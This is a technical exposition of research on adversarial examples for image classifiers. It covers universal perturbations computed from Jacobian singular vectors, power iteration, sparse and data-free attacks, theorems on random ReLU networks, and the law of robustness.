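When a Jacobian's stable rank is low, a perturbation in a random direction changes a layer's output far less than one of the same size in the worst direction. The worst direction is a singular vector of the Jacobian, which an attacker who knows the weights can compute. The same vector often fools the network on thousands of images, which makes it a universal perturbation.

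### One perturbation for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first universal perturbations, using an iterative search rather than singular vectors. The search starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If adding v to an image does not yet change its predicted class, DeepFool finds the smallest further change that takes the perturbed image across a decision boundary, and the algorithm adds this change to v. Whenever v exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. It repeats its passes through the images until v fools the desired share of them.

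The perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of these images.

An l2 version of the universal perturbation, with a length of 4% of the average image's, fooled GoogLeNet on 82% of new images. It is about 21 times as long as the perturbations DeepFool tailors to each image, which have a length of 0.19%. If the boundaries were flat, Gaussian noise as long as the universal perturbation would cross with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁵, so a universal perturbation must be much better aligned with the gradients than a random direction. The alignment can still be weak, because at this length a cosine of 0.048 with the gradient is enough to reach a flat boundary,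 compared with 0.0026 for a typical random direction.

There is no single best universal perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images, they got different perturbations, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. They also retrained one network on images with universal perturbations added. This cut the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

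The same group, joined by Stefano Soatto, later traced universal perturbations to the curvature of the decision boundary. If the boundary bends towards the image, as the surface of a ball does around a point inside it, every point beyond the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point has a different class. A perturbation therefore succeeds once it moves the image a distance r in the direction of that nearest point, however far it also moves the image sideways. Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature condition is hard to check, because it refers to the nearest boundary point of each input, and that the theory guarantees a universal perturbation only inside a subspace already aligned with the network's gradients.

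### The (p,q)-singular vector

Khrulkov and Oseledets replaced the search for boundary crossings with a problem about matrices. Let J be the Jacobian of a hidden layer. They look for the vector v that

maximises ‖Jv‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1,

and call it the (p,q)-singular vector. With p = q = 2 it is the ordinary leading right singular vector, and the maximum is the operator norm. The choice of p sets the attacker's budget, so p = ∞ puts the same limit on every colour value. The choice of q determines how to measure the layer's movement, and a large q gives most weight to the units that move most.

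For a universal perturbation, they stack the Jacobians of several images into one tall matrix. Then ‖Jv‖_q raised to the power q is the sum of the same quantity over the images. For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, this matrix has about 7.7 trillion entries and would take up some 30 terabytes. The generalised power method, which David Boyd published in 1974, avoids storing it. Each round turns the current v into a better one:

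1. Compute u = Jv, the layer's movement.
2. Replace each coordinate u_i with sign(u_i)|u_i|^(q−1).
3. Compute w = Jᵀu, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J.
4. Replace each coordinate w_i with sign(w_i)|w_i|^(p′−1), where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, and rescale the result so that its p-norm is 1.

Steps 1 to 3 compute the direction of the gradient of ‖Jv‖_q with respect to v. Step 4 picks the allowed vector that has the largest inner product with this gradient. With p = q = 2, the powers change nothing, so each round multiplies v by JᵀJ and rescales it. With p = ∞, p′ is 1 and v becomes the vector of signs of w. For a network with a single output, one round then gives the sign-of-gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Khrulkov and Oseledets point out this link but wrongly assign it to p = 1.

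Standard deep learning software can compute both Jv and Jᵀu without forming J. If h(x) is the layer's output, Jᵀu is the gradient of u·h(x) with respect to x, with u held fixed, and computing it takes one backward pass. The product (Jᵀu)·v is linear in u, and its gradient with respect to u is Jv.

For the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the leading right singular vector is (0.707, 0.707). Starting from (1, 0), the first round of power iteration gives (0.781, 0.625) and the second gives (0.716, 0.698).

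### Why a random start is enough

The starting vector is the sum of a component along the leading singular vector and an orthogonal remainder. Each round with p = q = 2 multiplies the component by σ₁² and the remainder's length by at most σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. The ratio of the component's length to the remainder's therefore grows by a factor of at least (σ₁/σ₂)² per round.

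A random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with the leading singular vector. On ImageNet, its component orthogonal to the singular vector is therefore about 388 times as long as its component along it. Reducing the orthogonal component to a tenth of the other means cutting this ratio by a factor of 3,880. If σ₁/σ₂ = 1.5, each round of power iteration cuts it by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, so 11 rounds are enough.

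| σ₁/σ₂ | Rounds for CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | Rounds for ImageNet, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 65 | 85 |
| 1.1 | 34 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

Power iteration can start from a random direction, even if it is useless as an attack in 150,528 dimensions, because the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of d. About 8% of random vectors have less than a tenth of the typical overlap with the top singular vector, and they need about three more rounds when σ₁/σ₂ = 1.5. If σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, the method takes a long time to separate the two singular vectors, but this matters little for the attack because the Jacobian stretches any mixture of them almost as much as the top one.

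There is no such guarantee for most other values of p and q. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, list the standard cases. When p = ∞ and q is 1 or 2, finding the maximum is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The best v has every coordinate equal to 1 or −1, which leaves 2^d candidates, and the power method can get stuck at one that is not the best. When q = ∞, the problem is easy in principle because the answer comes from a single row of J, but finding that row requires going through the whole matrix. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore mostly used p = ∞ and q = 10.

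### Perturbations from 64 images

The fooling rate of their perturbations varied with the layer they attacked. The table shows the layers for which they report rates, ordered by depth for the two VGG networks. The perturbations were again limited to 10 per colour value.

| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% |
| VGG-16 | Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% |
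| VGG-16 | Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% |
| VGG-16 | Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19 | Block 3, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19 | Block 3, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | Block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet50 | First convolution | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet50 | A layer in stage 3 | 19 | 35% |
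| ResNet50 | A layer in stage 5 | 139 | 34% |

With q = 5 instead of 10, the rate for VGG-19 rose to about 63%. As few as 16 images gave a rate of 56%. A run with 32 images and 30 rounds took about a minute and reached roughly 60%, while the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ten minutes with 128 images and reached about 20%.

A higher singular value did not reliably mean a higher fooling rate. In both VGG networks, the layer with the smallest singular value in the table gave the perturbation with the highest fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest using the singular value as a measure of robustness, because the VGG networks have larger values than ResNet50 and are easier to fool. But a hidden layer's singular values depend on the arbitrary scale of its outputs. If we multiply a layer's weights and biases by 10 in a ReLU network, its singular values also grow by a factor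 of 10, but dividing the next layer's weights by 10 keeps every prediction unchanged.

So few images may suffice because a ReLU network's Jacobians contain the same weight matrices for every image and differ only in the diagonal matrices that switch units on or off. An early layer's Jacobian contains few of these diagonal matrices, so it has a lot in common across images. This fits the finding that layers near the input generally gave stronger perturbations than layers near the output.

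Different networks share some of this structure. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed for those two networks did. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that the VGG-19 perturbation looks like a pattern of edges, which the first layers of most image networks detect.

### Eigenvectors of the gradient directions

An attacker can also find a universal direction by combining attacks on individual images. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, run an ordinary attack on each of a few images, scale every perturbation to length 1, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's leading right singular vector is the universal direction. The method doesn't use the network's hidden layers, and the ordinary attack can be a gradient step,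 the sign of the gradient or DeepFool.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove when such directions are viable, meaning that they contain at least a share α of the gradient's length for most inputs. Let v(x) be the unit vector along the gradient at x, and let M be the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the inputs. The eigenvalues of M sum to 1, because every v(x) has length 1. Suppose the k largest sum to s, and let V be the span of their eigenvectors. For any α below √s, V is then viable with exception rate

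ν = (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

To prove the bound, let ν′ be the true share of inputs that fail the requirement. The squared length of the projection of v(x) onto V averages s. It is less than α² for inputs that fail the requirement and at most 1 for the rest, so s ≤ (1 − ν′) + ν′α². Solving for ν′ gives the bound.

With s = 0.9, the subspace V contains at least half of the gradient's length for at least 86.7% of inputs. For those inputs, a flat boundary is at most 2r away within V. A random subspace would need about d/4 dimensions to contain half of the gradient's length, or 37,632 for ImageNet. If s is 0.3, the theorem guarantees the same alignment for 6.7% of inputs.

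Dohmatob and colleagues call M a covariance matrix and subtract the mean gradient direction before computing it in their experiments, but their proof requires M without this subtraction. For a linear classifier, every v(x) is the same vector, so M has an eigenvalue of 1 whose eigenvector is the perfect attack. Subtracting the mean makes the matrix zero and removes the attack direction. In their experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the centred matrix still stood out, and the fooling rate of its eigenvector rose quickly with the budget.

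Kamath and colleagues prove a version for k = 1. It assumes that crossing the flat surface tangent to the decision boundary at the point nearest the image always changes the class, which a boundary bending towards the image would ensure. If the top eigenvalue is λ, with eigenvector v, a perturbation along v that is 1/α times as long as the longest single-image perturbation lowers the original fooling rate by at most a fraction (1 − λ)/(1 − α²). But the proof lets the attacker choose between v and −v for each image. A universal perturbation has the same sign for every image, and the theorem guarantees that one of the two signs fools at least half the share of images guaranteed when the sign can vary.

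In practice, λ seems to be well below 1. The singular vector computed from the gradients of 64 images, scaled to 14% of the average image's length, fooled VGG-19 on 38% of the validation images, VGG-16 on 34% and ResNet50 on 28%. At 4% of the average length, the rates were 10% to 13%. If most gradients pointed along one line, a perturbation a few times as long as DeepFool's would have fooled the networks on most images, and even the 4% perturbation is many times that long.

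The hidden-layer attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets appears to be stronger, with 60%, 52% and 44% on the same three networks. The budgets are hard to compare because Kamath and colleagues rescaled the images, which stretches distances by a factor of about 4.4. In their units, a change of 10 to every colour value has a length of about 67, close to the 64 that corresponds to the 14% budget. Khrulkov and Oseledets also searched for the best layer and q, which gave their attack an advantage.

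### How many examples the eigenvector needs

To explain why 64 images are enough, Kamath and colleagues use a form of concentration of measure for matrices. Let M̂ be the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over m random examples. With constant probability, the operator norm of M̂ − M is at most ηλ once m exceeds a constant times

(log d)/(η²λ).

The required number of examples does not depend on the size of the dataset, and it grows only with the logarithm of the dimension d. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies d by 49 but the required number of examples by only 1.5. The factor 1/λ is roughly the number of directions the gradients are spread over, much like the stable rank.

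A small error in the matrix can cause a large error in its top eigenvector. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, any combination of their eigenvectors is also a top eigenvector, and a tiny disturbance can change which one is computed. Kamath and colleagues therefore assume that the second eigenvalue is smaller than λ by at least γλ. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the estimated eigenvector is then within about η/γ of the true one.

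An attacker does not need this gap. Let v̂ be the top unit eigenvector of M̂. Its average squared cosine with the gradients is v̂ᵀMv̂, which is at least v̂ᵀM̂v̂ − ηλ. Since v̂ maximizes uᵀM̂u over unit vectors u, v̂ᵀM̂v̂ is at least the value at the true top eigenvector, which is at least λ − ηλ. So the average squared cosine for v̂ is at least (1 − 2η)λ, whether or not v̂ is close to the true eigenvector.

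The theorem still requires more examples than were needed in the experiments. With λ = 0.2 and η = 0.25, the expression for ImageNet is about 950 before multiplying by the unknown constant. In the experiments, 64 images worked as well as 128 or 1,024.

### Projected gradient attacks as power iteration

Power iteration also describes what PGD does on a single image. Roth and colleagues consider the loss ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q, the distance between the outputs for the perturbed and the clean image. Where the network is linear, this equals ‖Jδ‖_q. Computing its gradient with respect to δ takes a forward product with J and a backward product with Jᵀ, as in the first three steps of the power method. The only difference is that PGD adds this gradient to the current δ, whereas the power method replaces δ with it, and this difference disappears if the step is so long that the old δ no longer matters.

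Within the linear region, the largest possible loss under a budget ε is ε times the (p,q)-operator norm of J, meaning the maximum of ‖Jv‖_q over vectors with ‖v‖_p = 1. Adversarial training with this attack thus penalises the norm at the training images. The theorem establishes the equivalence under four conditions:

- All perturbations within the budget leave the same ReLU units active, so the network is exactly linear there.
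- The step size goes to infinity.
- The attack uses the distance between outputs as its loss.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.

The equivalence holds for the value of the norm that the power method computes. Where computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, both procedures may miss the true maximum in the same way.

The third condition excludes the most common form of adversarial training, in which the attack uses the cross-entropy loss and the correct label. In that case, u comes from the derivative of the loss rather than from steps 1 and 2, and it points away from the correct class. The attack still multiplies by Jᵀ, but its goal is to move the outputs in a way that harms the prediction, not just to move them a lot.

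Power iteration on the outputs converges especially quickly in a ten-class network. J has only ten rows, so the first round removes everything in v outside a ten-dimensional subspace. The remaining unwanted part is typically about three times as long as the wanted part, compared with 55 times on CIFAR-10 in general. With σ₁/σ₂ = 1.5, it takes 5 rounds to reduce the unwanted part to a tenth of the wanted part's length. Roth and colleagues argue that a single round is usually not enough, which would explain why networks trained against one-step attacks often fail against attacks with many steps.

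Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the link between adversarial training and the Jacobian's largest singular value, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network. One group of networks was trained adversarially. The other was trained with a direct penalty on the largest singular value at each training image, set to give the same accuracy on clean images. The two groups were equally robust to ten-step PGD. Penalizing the operator norms of the separate weight matrices, which ignores the data, improved robustness little. That penalty targets the product of the layers' norms, which can be large because of regions that contain no images.

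The perturbations also aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, and the alignment weakened for lower-ranked vectors. Roth and colleagues did not find this pattern in a network with random weights.

### Changing only a few pixels

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, add one step to the power method. After multiplying by Jᵀ, they set all but the largest coordinates of w to zero. They gradually reduce the number of coordinates they keep, because an abrupt cut makes the method more likely to settle on a poor choice of pixels. The final perturbation changes 5% of the pixels, by up to the full range from black to white.

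| Network | Sparse attack | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| ResNet101 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| ViT base | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The dense attack is the earlier method with its usual limit of 10 out of 255, so its perturbation is much smaller than the sparse one. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the dense perturbation has an l2 length of about 15, while the sparse one has a length of at least 50. A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. On ResNet152, the sparse attack matched the dense attack's fooling rate by changing 0.27% of the pixels, or about 135. That perturbation has an l2 length between 12 and 20, depending on how many of each pixel's three colour values change. The sparse attack therefore needs about the same l2 length for the same effect, but it changes far fewer pixels.

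Kuvshinova and colleagues computed each perturbation from 256 images, but used another 5,000 to choose the layer, q and the size of the altered patches. For ViT, which cuts an image into square patches before processing it, the altered pixels form a nearly regular grid along the borders between these squares. The perturbation computed for InceptionV3 fooled ResNet101 on 98% of images, more than the perturbation computed for ResNet101 itself did.

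Their results disagree with the earlier ones on the best q. For most networks the fooling rate fell as q rose, and q = 1 was best for all nine sparse attacks in their main comparison. Khrulkov and Oseledets had found that the fooling rate for VGG-19 was highest near q = 5. Both studies found that the early layers are the best to attack.

### Attacks without any images

An attacker may not need any images if the weights account for most of what different images' Jacobians have in common. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) introduces IntriUAP, a method that computes the leading right singular vector of each linear layer's weight matrix. It then adjusts a single input perturbation to maximize its total overlap with these vectors as it passes through the network.

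The theoretical justification for the method is that the nonlinear layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. This shows that only the linear layers can amplify a perturbation, but it doesn't show that one perturbation can line up with the leading directions of every linear layer at once. The evidence for the method is therefore its fooling rates, measured under the usual limit of 10 on the change to each colour value.

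| Network | All layers known | First half known | First quarter known |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.0% | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 67.1% | 58.0% |
| VGG-19 | 92.3% | 78.6% | 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

When the attacker knows all layers, the success rate on ResNet152 is 65.5%. On AlexNet and the VGG networks, IntriUAP beats the other data-free attacks compared and comes within about six percentage points of the best attacks that use training images. On GoogLeNet, an earlier data-free method reaches 87.6%. If the attacker knows only half of the linear layers, the success rate falls by 26 percentage points on VGG-16 and 14 on VGG-19. Yan and Tian state a drop of only 4%, which is true of AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

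### Where linearisation fails

All of these methods treat the network as a matrix, at least near an image. Khrulkov and Oseledets justify this on the grounds that adversarial perturbations are small. A change of 10 to each colour value is hard to see, but its l2 length is 15, nearly 40 times the typical distance to the decision boundary implied by DeepFool's results for GoogLeNet. Over that distance, many ReLU units switch on or off, so the Jacobian at the original image may no longer describe the network.

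Roth and colleagues compared the actual movement of the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10 with the movement that the Jacobian predicts. Networks with ordinary training departed from the linear prediction at much smaller perturbations than networks with adversarial training, which stayed nearly linear up to the perturbation budget used in training. In the ordinary networks, the Jacobian's largest singular value also grew with the size of the perturbation. The theorem about power iteration therefore describes adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones.

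Even in an exactly linear network, a hidden layer can move a long way while the scores barely change, as in the Gaussian layer with 10,000 units. The scores can also change a lot without changing the predicted class. Suppose one unit perturbation raises all ten class scores by 1, and another raises the score of one wrong class by 1.5 and lowers that of the correct class by 1.5. The first moves the output vector by 3.16 and the second by 2.12, so maximising ‖Jv‖ selects the first. But the first doesn't change the predicted class of any image, while the second reduces the correct class's lead over that wrong class by 3.

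A singular vector also has no preferred sign, since v and −v change a linear layer's output by the same amount. If v pushes an image towards the nearest boundary, −v pushes it away. An attacker who wants to change the class should therefore apply the method to differences between class scores, or test both signs on a few images. The hidden-layer attacks do neither but still fool about half of all images. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that their perturbations sometimes sharply lowered the probability of the predicted class without changing the prediction, so an attack can change an image's representation considerably without counting towards the fooling rate.

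## Networks with random weights and the parameter cost of smoothness

In a wide network with random weights, unlike in many trained networks, the linear approximation provably holds over the distance needed to cross the decision boundary. Here the Gaussian vector is the list of weights, and concentration of measure makes almost every such network vulnerable to adversarial attack at almost any given input.

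### One gradient step in a two-layer network

Take a ReLU network with m hidden units and one output,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_ℓ max(0, w_ℓ·x), with ℓ running from 1 to m.

The coordinates of each w_ℓ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/d, so w_ℓ has length about 1. Each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is fixed and has length √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that a perturbation of constant length flips the sign of f(x).

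First, the output f(x) is of order 1. Each w_ℓ·x is a standard Gaussian variable, so the square of max(0, w_ℓ·x) has mean 1/2. The random signs make the cross terms average to zero, so f(x) has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and its typical size is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

Second, the gradient also has length of order 1. It equals 1/√m times the sum of a_ℓ w_ℓ over the active units, where w_ℓ·x > 0. Whether a unit is active depends only on the component of w_ℓ along x, and the rest of w_ℓ is an independent Gaussian vector. Since about half of the units are active, the gradient is nearly a Gaussian vector with length close to 0.71. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, r = |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, then behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. In any dimension, its median is 0.67 and it is below 2 in about 95% of cases.

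Third, the gradient changes little near the input. In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length 2 rotates the input by about 2/55 of a radian and switches only 1.15% of the units on or off. If the perturbation is chosen independently of the weights, this changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. If the change also stays within 15% along the attacker's path, a step of length 2r against the gradient takes the output from f(x) to between −0.7f(x) and −1.3f(x). The output then changes sign, even though the perturbation is smaller than the input by a factor of order √d.

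The attacker's step depends on the weights, so the proof has to control the gradient for all short perturbations at once. Bubeck and colleagues check a fine grid of perturbations and then bound how much the gradient can change between grid points. The second part is easy with smooth activation functions, but ReLU units can switch abruptly. At most 4d of them switch within one cell of the grid, and together they change the gradient by about √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. This change is small only if the number of hidden units, m, is much larger than the number of inputs, d.

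Knowing the gradient lets an attacker use a perturbation shorter by the full factor of √d here. A random perturbation of length 2 typically changes the output by only 0.026, so an attacker using random noise needs a perturbation roughly as long as the input.

The attacker can also use the same direction, up to sign, for every input. Bubeck and colleagues note that the sum of a_ℓ w_ℓ over all units, active or not, works as an attack direction. Its cosine with the gradient at any given x is about 0.71, so the perturbation needs to be only √2 times as long as one along the gradient. A single vector of length 2.8, added to inputs with negative scores and subtracted from those with positive scores, flips the sign of the score for about 95% of inputs on average over networks. This universal perturbation exists because max(0, t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the linear term t/2 contributes the same gradient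 at every input.

In experiments with 100 random networks and 100 inputs each, the gradient length and the smallest successful step barely changed with d or m. With one hidden layer, every attack succeeded once both d and m exceeded 50. But the search allowed steps up to 20 times the gradient. For ReLU units, such a step is about 14 long, twice the length of an input with d = 50. The stable step size is therefore better evidence for the theorem than the 100% success rate.

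### Other widths, depths and activation functions

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack follows the gradient, recomputing it continuously, and works as long as the gradient never becomes short, even if its direction changes. To guarantee that the gradient stays long enough, they assume that each layer is much narrower than the one before. A random matrix with many more columns than rows can still produce every output direction after losing most of its columns, so switching off many units cannot make the gradient vanish.

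Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, remove the requirement that layers shrink. They write the difference between two gradients as a sum with one term per layer, each accounting for the units that switch there. The narrowest layer up to that one limits how many dimensions the perturbed signals can occupy, and therefore how many grid points the proof must check. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, avoid the grid because they need the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. The outputs before and after a step in that direction depend on the weights through a few projections, and once these are fixed, the remaining components of the weights are still Gaussian and independent.

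| Result | Network | Widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Continuous gradient descent |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | Less than exponential in d | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | From about d log² d to exp(d^0.24) | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
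| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth, almost any activation | All widths grow, with no upper limit | One step |

In every row, the perturbation is smaller than the input by a factor of order √d, up to logarithms or other slowly growing factors. Montanari and Wu's result also covers the infinite-width limit, where the network becomes a Gaussian process.

These theorems concern very large dimensions. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires every layer to be wider than a power of log d_max, where d_max is the largest width. With one hidden layer and d_max = 3,072, the power is 240 and the required width exceeds 10²¹⁶. The experiments suggest that the conclusion holds for far smaller networks, but the proofs do not establish this for them.

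Bartlett and colleagues show that a sufficiently wide random ReLU network with at least d³ layers gives nearly the same output for all inputs of equal length, so no perturbation that preserves length changes the output's sign. This happens because each layer reduces the angle between two inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are 71 degrees apart after one wide layer, 60 degrees after two and about 5 degrees after a hundred. Montanari and Wu object that such a network is not a useful classifier, because it puts every input in the same class. If a deep network assigns a fixed share of the input sphere to each class, the isoperimetric inequality again guarantees nearby adversarial examples. Whether one gradient step can find them is an open question.

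Convolutional networks took longer to analyze because they reuse the same few weights at every position and so have much less randomness. Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that they have adversarial examples, without restricting the width, but the distance was larger than necessary and the proof gave no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that one gradient step finds adversarial examples at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which is optimal. The proof uses a Fourier transform to split each convolution into small independent blocks, one for each frequency, and then applies standard random-matrix bounds to the singular values of every block.

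That theorem requires a smooth activation function, and the number of channels (values per position) must fall by a constant factor from layer to layer. Ordinary image networks start with a photograph's three channels and increase the number, so the theorem does not cover them, even before training.

### Restricted attackers and Lipschitz constants

An attacker confined to a subspace can exploit the same near-linearity. If a flat boundary is at distance r = 1 in d = 3,072 dimensions, the distance to it within a random subspace of dimension k = 100 is about 5.5. But a random ReLU network's gradient changes by about 25% over that distance, and the subspace contains only 18% of the gradient's length. The theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues on viable subspaces therefore gives no guarantee in this case.

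The attack still works because most of the change in a wide random network is perpendicular to the attacker's path, although the theorem allows all of it to oppose the attacker. A direct calculation gives an output change only about 3% below the linear prediction, which raises the required length from 5.5 to 5.7. Looking only along the path, as Montanari and Wu do, is therefore even more useful for a restricted attacker than for an unrestricted one.

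The Lipschitz constant L is the network's slope at its steepest point, which could be much larger than its slope at x. For one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues give a bound on L of order √d, but they scale the weights differently. Their bound corresponds to an L of order 1 in the scaling used here. The steepest point is therefore only a constant factor steeper than a typical one, and the lower bound |f(x)|/L on the distance to the boundary is nearly tight.

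Research on lazy training, in which a very wide network's weights barely move from their random starting values, had already produced upper bounds on L. Geuchen and colleagues note that those papers gave no lower bounds, although the gradient bound of Bartlett and colleagues at a single point immediately implies one. For deeper networks, *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves an upper bound if the width is large enough, and the required width grows with the cube of the depth. For ten hidden layers and d = 3,072, it is about 28 million units per layer, times an unspecified constant.

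### What carries over to trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close to linear in the same way. In the easiest case, lazy training, a wide two-layer network starts from random weights and learns n labels of ±1 for random inputs. Fitting one label changes the network's gradient with respect to its input by only about 1/√d, and the changes for different training inputs are nearly perpendicular. The total change is roughly 0.6√(n/d), or 0.11 for 100 examples in 3,072 dimensions. The initial gradient has length 0.71, so training leaves it almost unchanged. A training input with output 1 is about 1.4 from the boundary, compared with an input length of 55.

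Once n is as large as d, training can replace the initial gradient entirely, and this argument no longer applies. CIFAR-10 is past that point, with 50,000 training images and d = 3,072. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem by Gal Vardi and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks that does not rely on random weights. It assumes that training converges to a network that classifies every training example correctly. It covers n only up to about √d, which is 55 examples for CIFAR-10.

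Daniely and Schacham also ran an experiment outside these limits. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, and scaled each image to length √d = 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The theory for random networks predicts a distance of order 1. The agreement in scale is suggestive, but the experiment used one dataset with a single value of d, so it cannot show how the distance depends on dimension.

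### The law of robustness

With more training examples than dimensions, one can apply concentration of measure to the data instead of the weights. The result is a lower bound on L that holds however the network was trained. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n independent training examples whose labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise with variance σ². Their theorem covers any family of functions with p adjustable parameters. With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − η satisfies

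L ≥ (η/σ)√(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Inputs now have length about 1, not √d. For completely random labels and a perfect fit, η and σ are both 1, and the bound is √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The last column of the table is 1/L, the distance within which the Lipschitz constant can guarantee that an output of 1 keeps its sign.

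| Parameters p | √(nd/p) | Guaranteed distance, relative to the input's length |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 1.8% |
| 1 million | 12.4 | 8.1% |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 26% |

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but the Lipschitz constant L is then at least of order √d. The guaranteed distance to a label change is 1/√d of the input's length, the same scale as in a random network. Keeping L of order 1 takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

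The proof starts with one fixed function f and random labels of ±1. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L = 10. On Gaussian inputs of length about 1, its values stay within about L/√d = 0.18 of their mean. The mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By the concentration inequality, f reaches +1 on a random input with probability at most exp(−d/2L²), or about 2 in 10 million. Around 25,000 training inputs have that label, so f fits all of them with probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰.

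The probability that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times the largest individual probability (the union bound), so a family can succeed only if N is large enough to offset how unlikely each function is to fit. Storing each of p parameters to six decimal digits gives 10^(6p) functions, so p must be at least about 28,000. For L = 2, p must be at least about 700,000. In general, the logarithm of N is proportional to p and must be at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

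To complete the proof, Bubeck and Sellke extend it to continuous parameters and to labels that are only partly noise. For continuous parameters, they replace the family with a fine grid and require that small parameter changes have limited effects on the function. For partly noisy labels, they show that a training error below σ² forces f to correlate with the noise, and concentration makes this just as unlikely for any fixed smooth function.

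The dependence on nd is essentially the best possible. Random inputs on the unit sphere are all at least 1 apart with high probability, so one can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. This takes n(d + 1) parameters and keeps L of order 1. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions and then place the bumps, which raises L to about √(nd/p).

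### Assumptions and constants

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy the same kind of concentration inequality as Gaussian vectors, or come from a mixture of such distributions. It also requires noisy labels, because without noise a simple smooth function might fit perfectly. Finally, it limits how large the parameters can be, because a single unbounded parameter can encode a choice among an enormous number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates the law this way.

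The law's constants matter a great deal at practical sizes. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) restates the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. For CIFAR-10 with 50,000 parameters, random labels and the most favourable values of the other quantities, it guarantees only L ≥ 0.055. Two inputs with opposite labels at the typical distance of √2 already require L ≥ 1.4. The law is therefore useful for showing how L scales with n, d and p, but the values in the table are not guarantees.

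Less label noise also weakens the law. If 1% of ±1 labels are wrong at random, σ is 0.2, and since η cannot exceed σ², the bound shrinks by a factor of five. The number of parameters needed to keep L of order 1 then falls from 154 million to about 6 million. The law does not apply if training stops once the network's error reaches the noise level.

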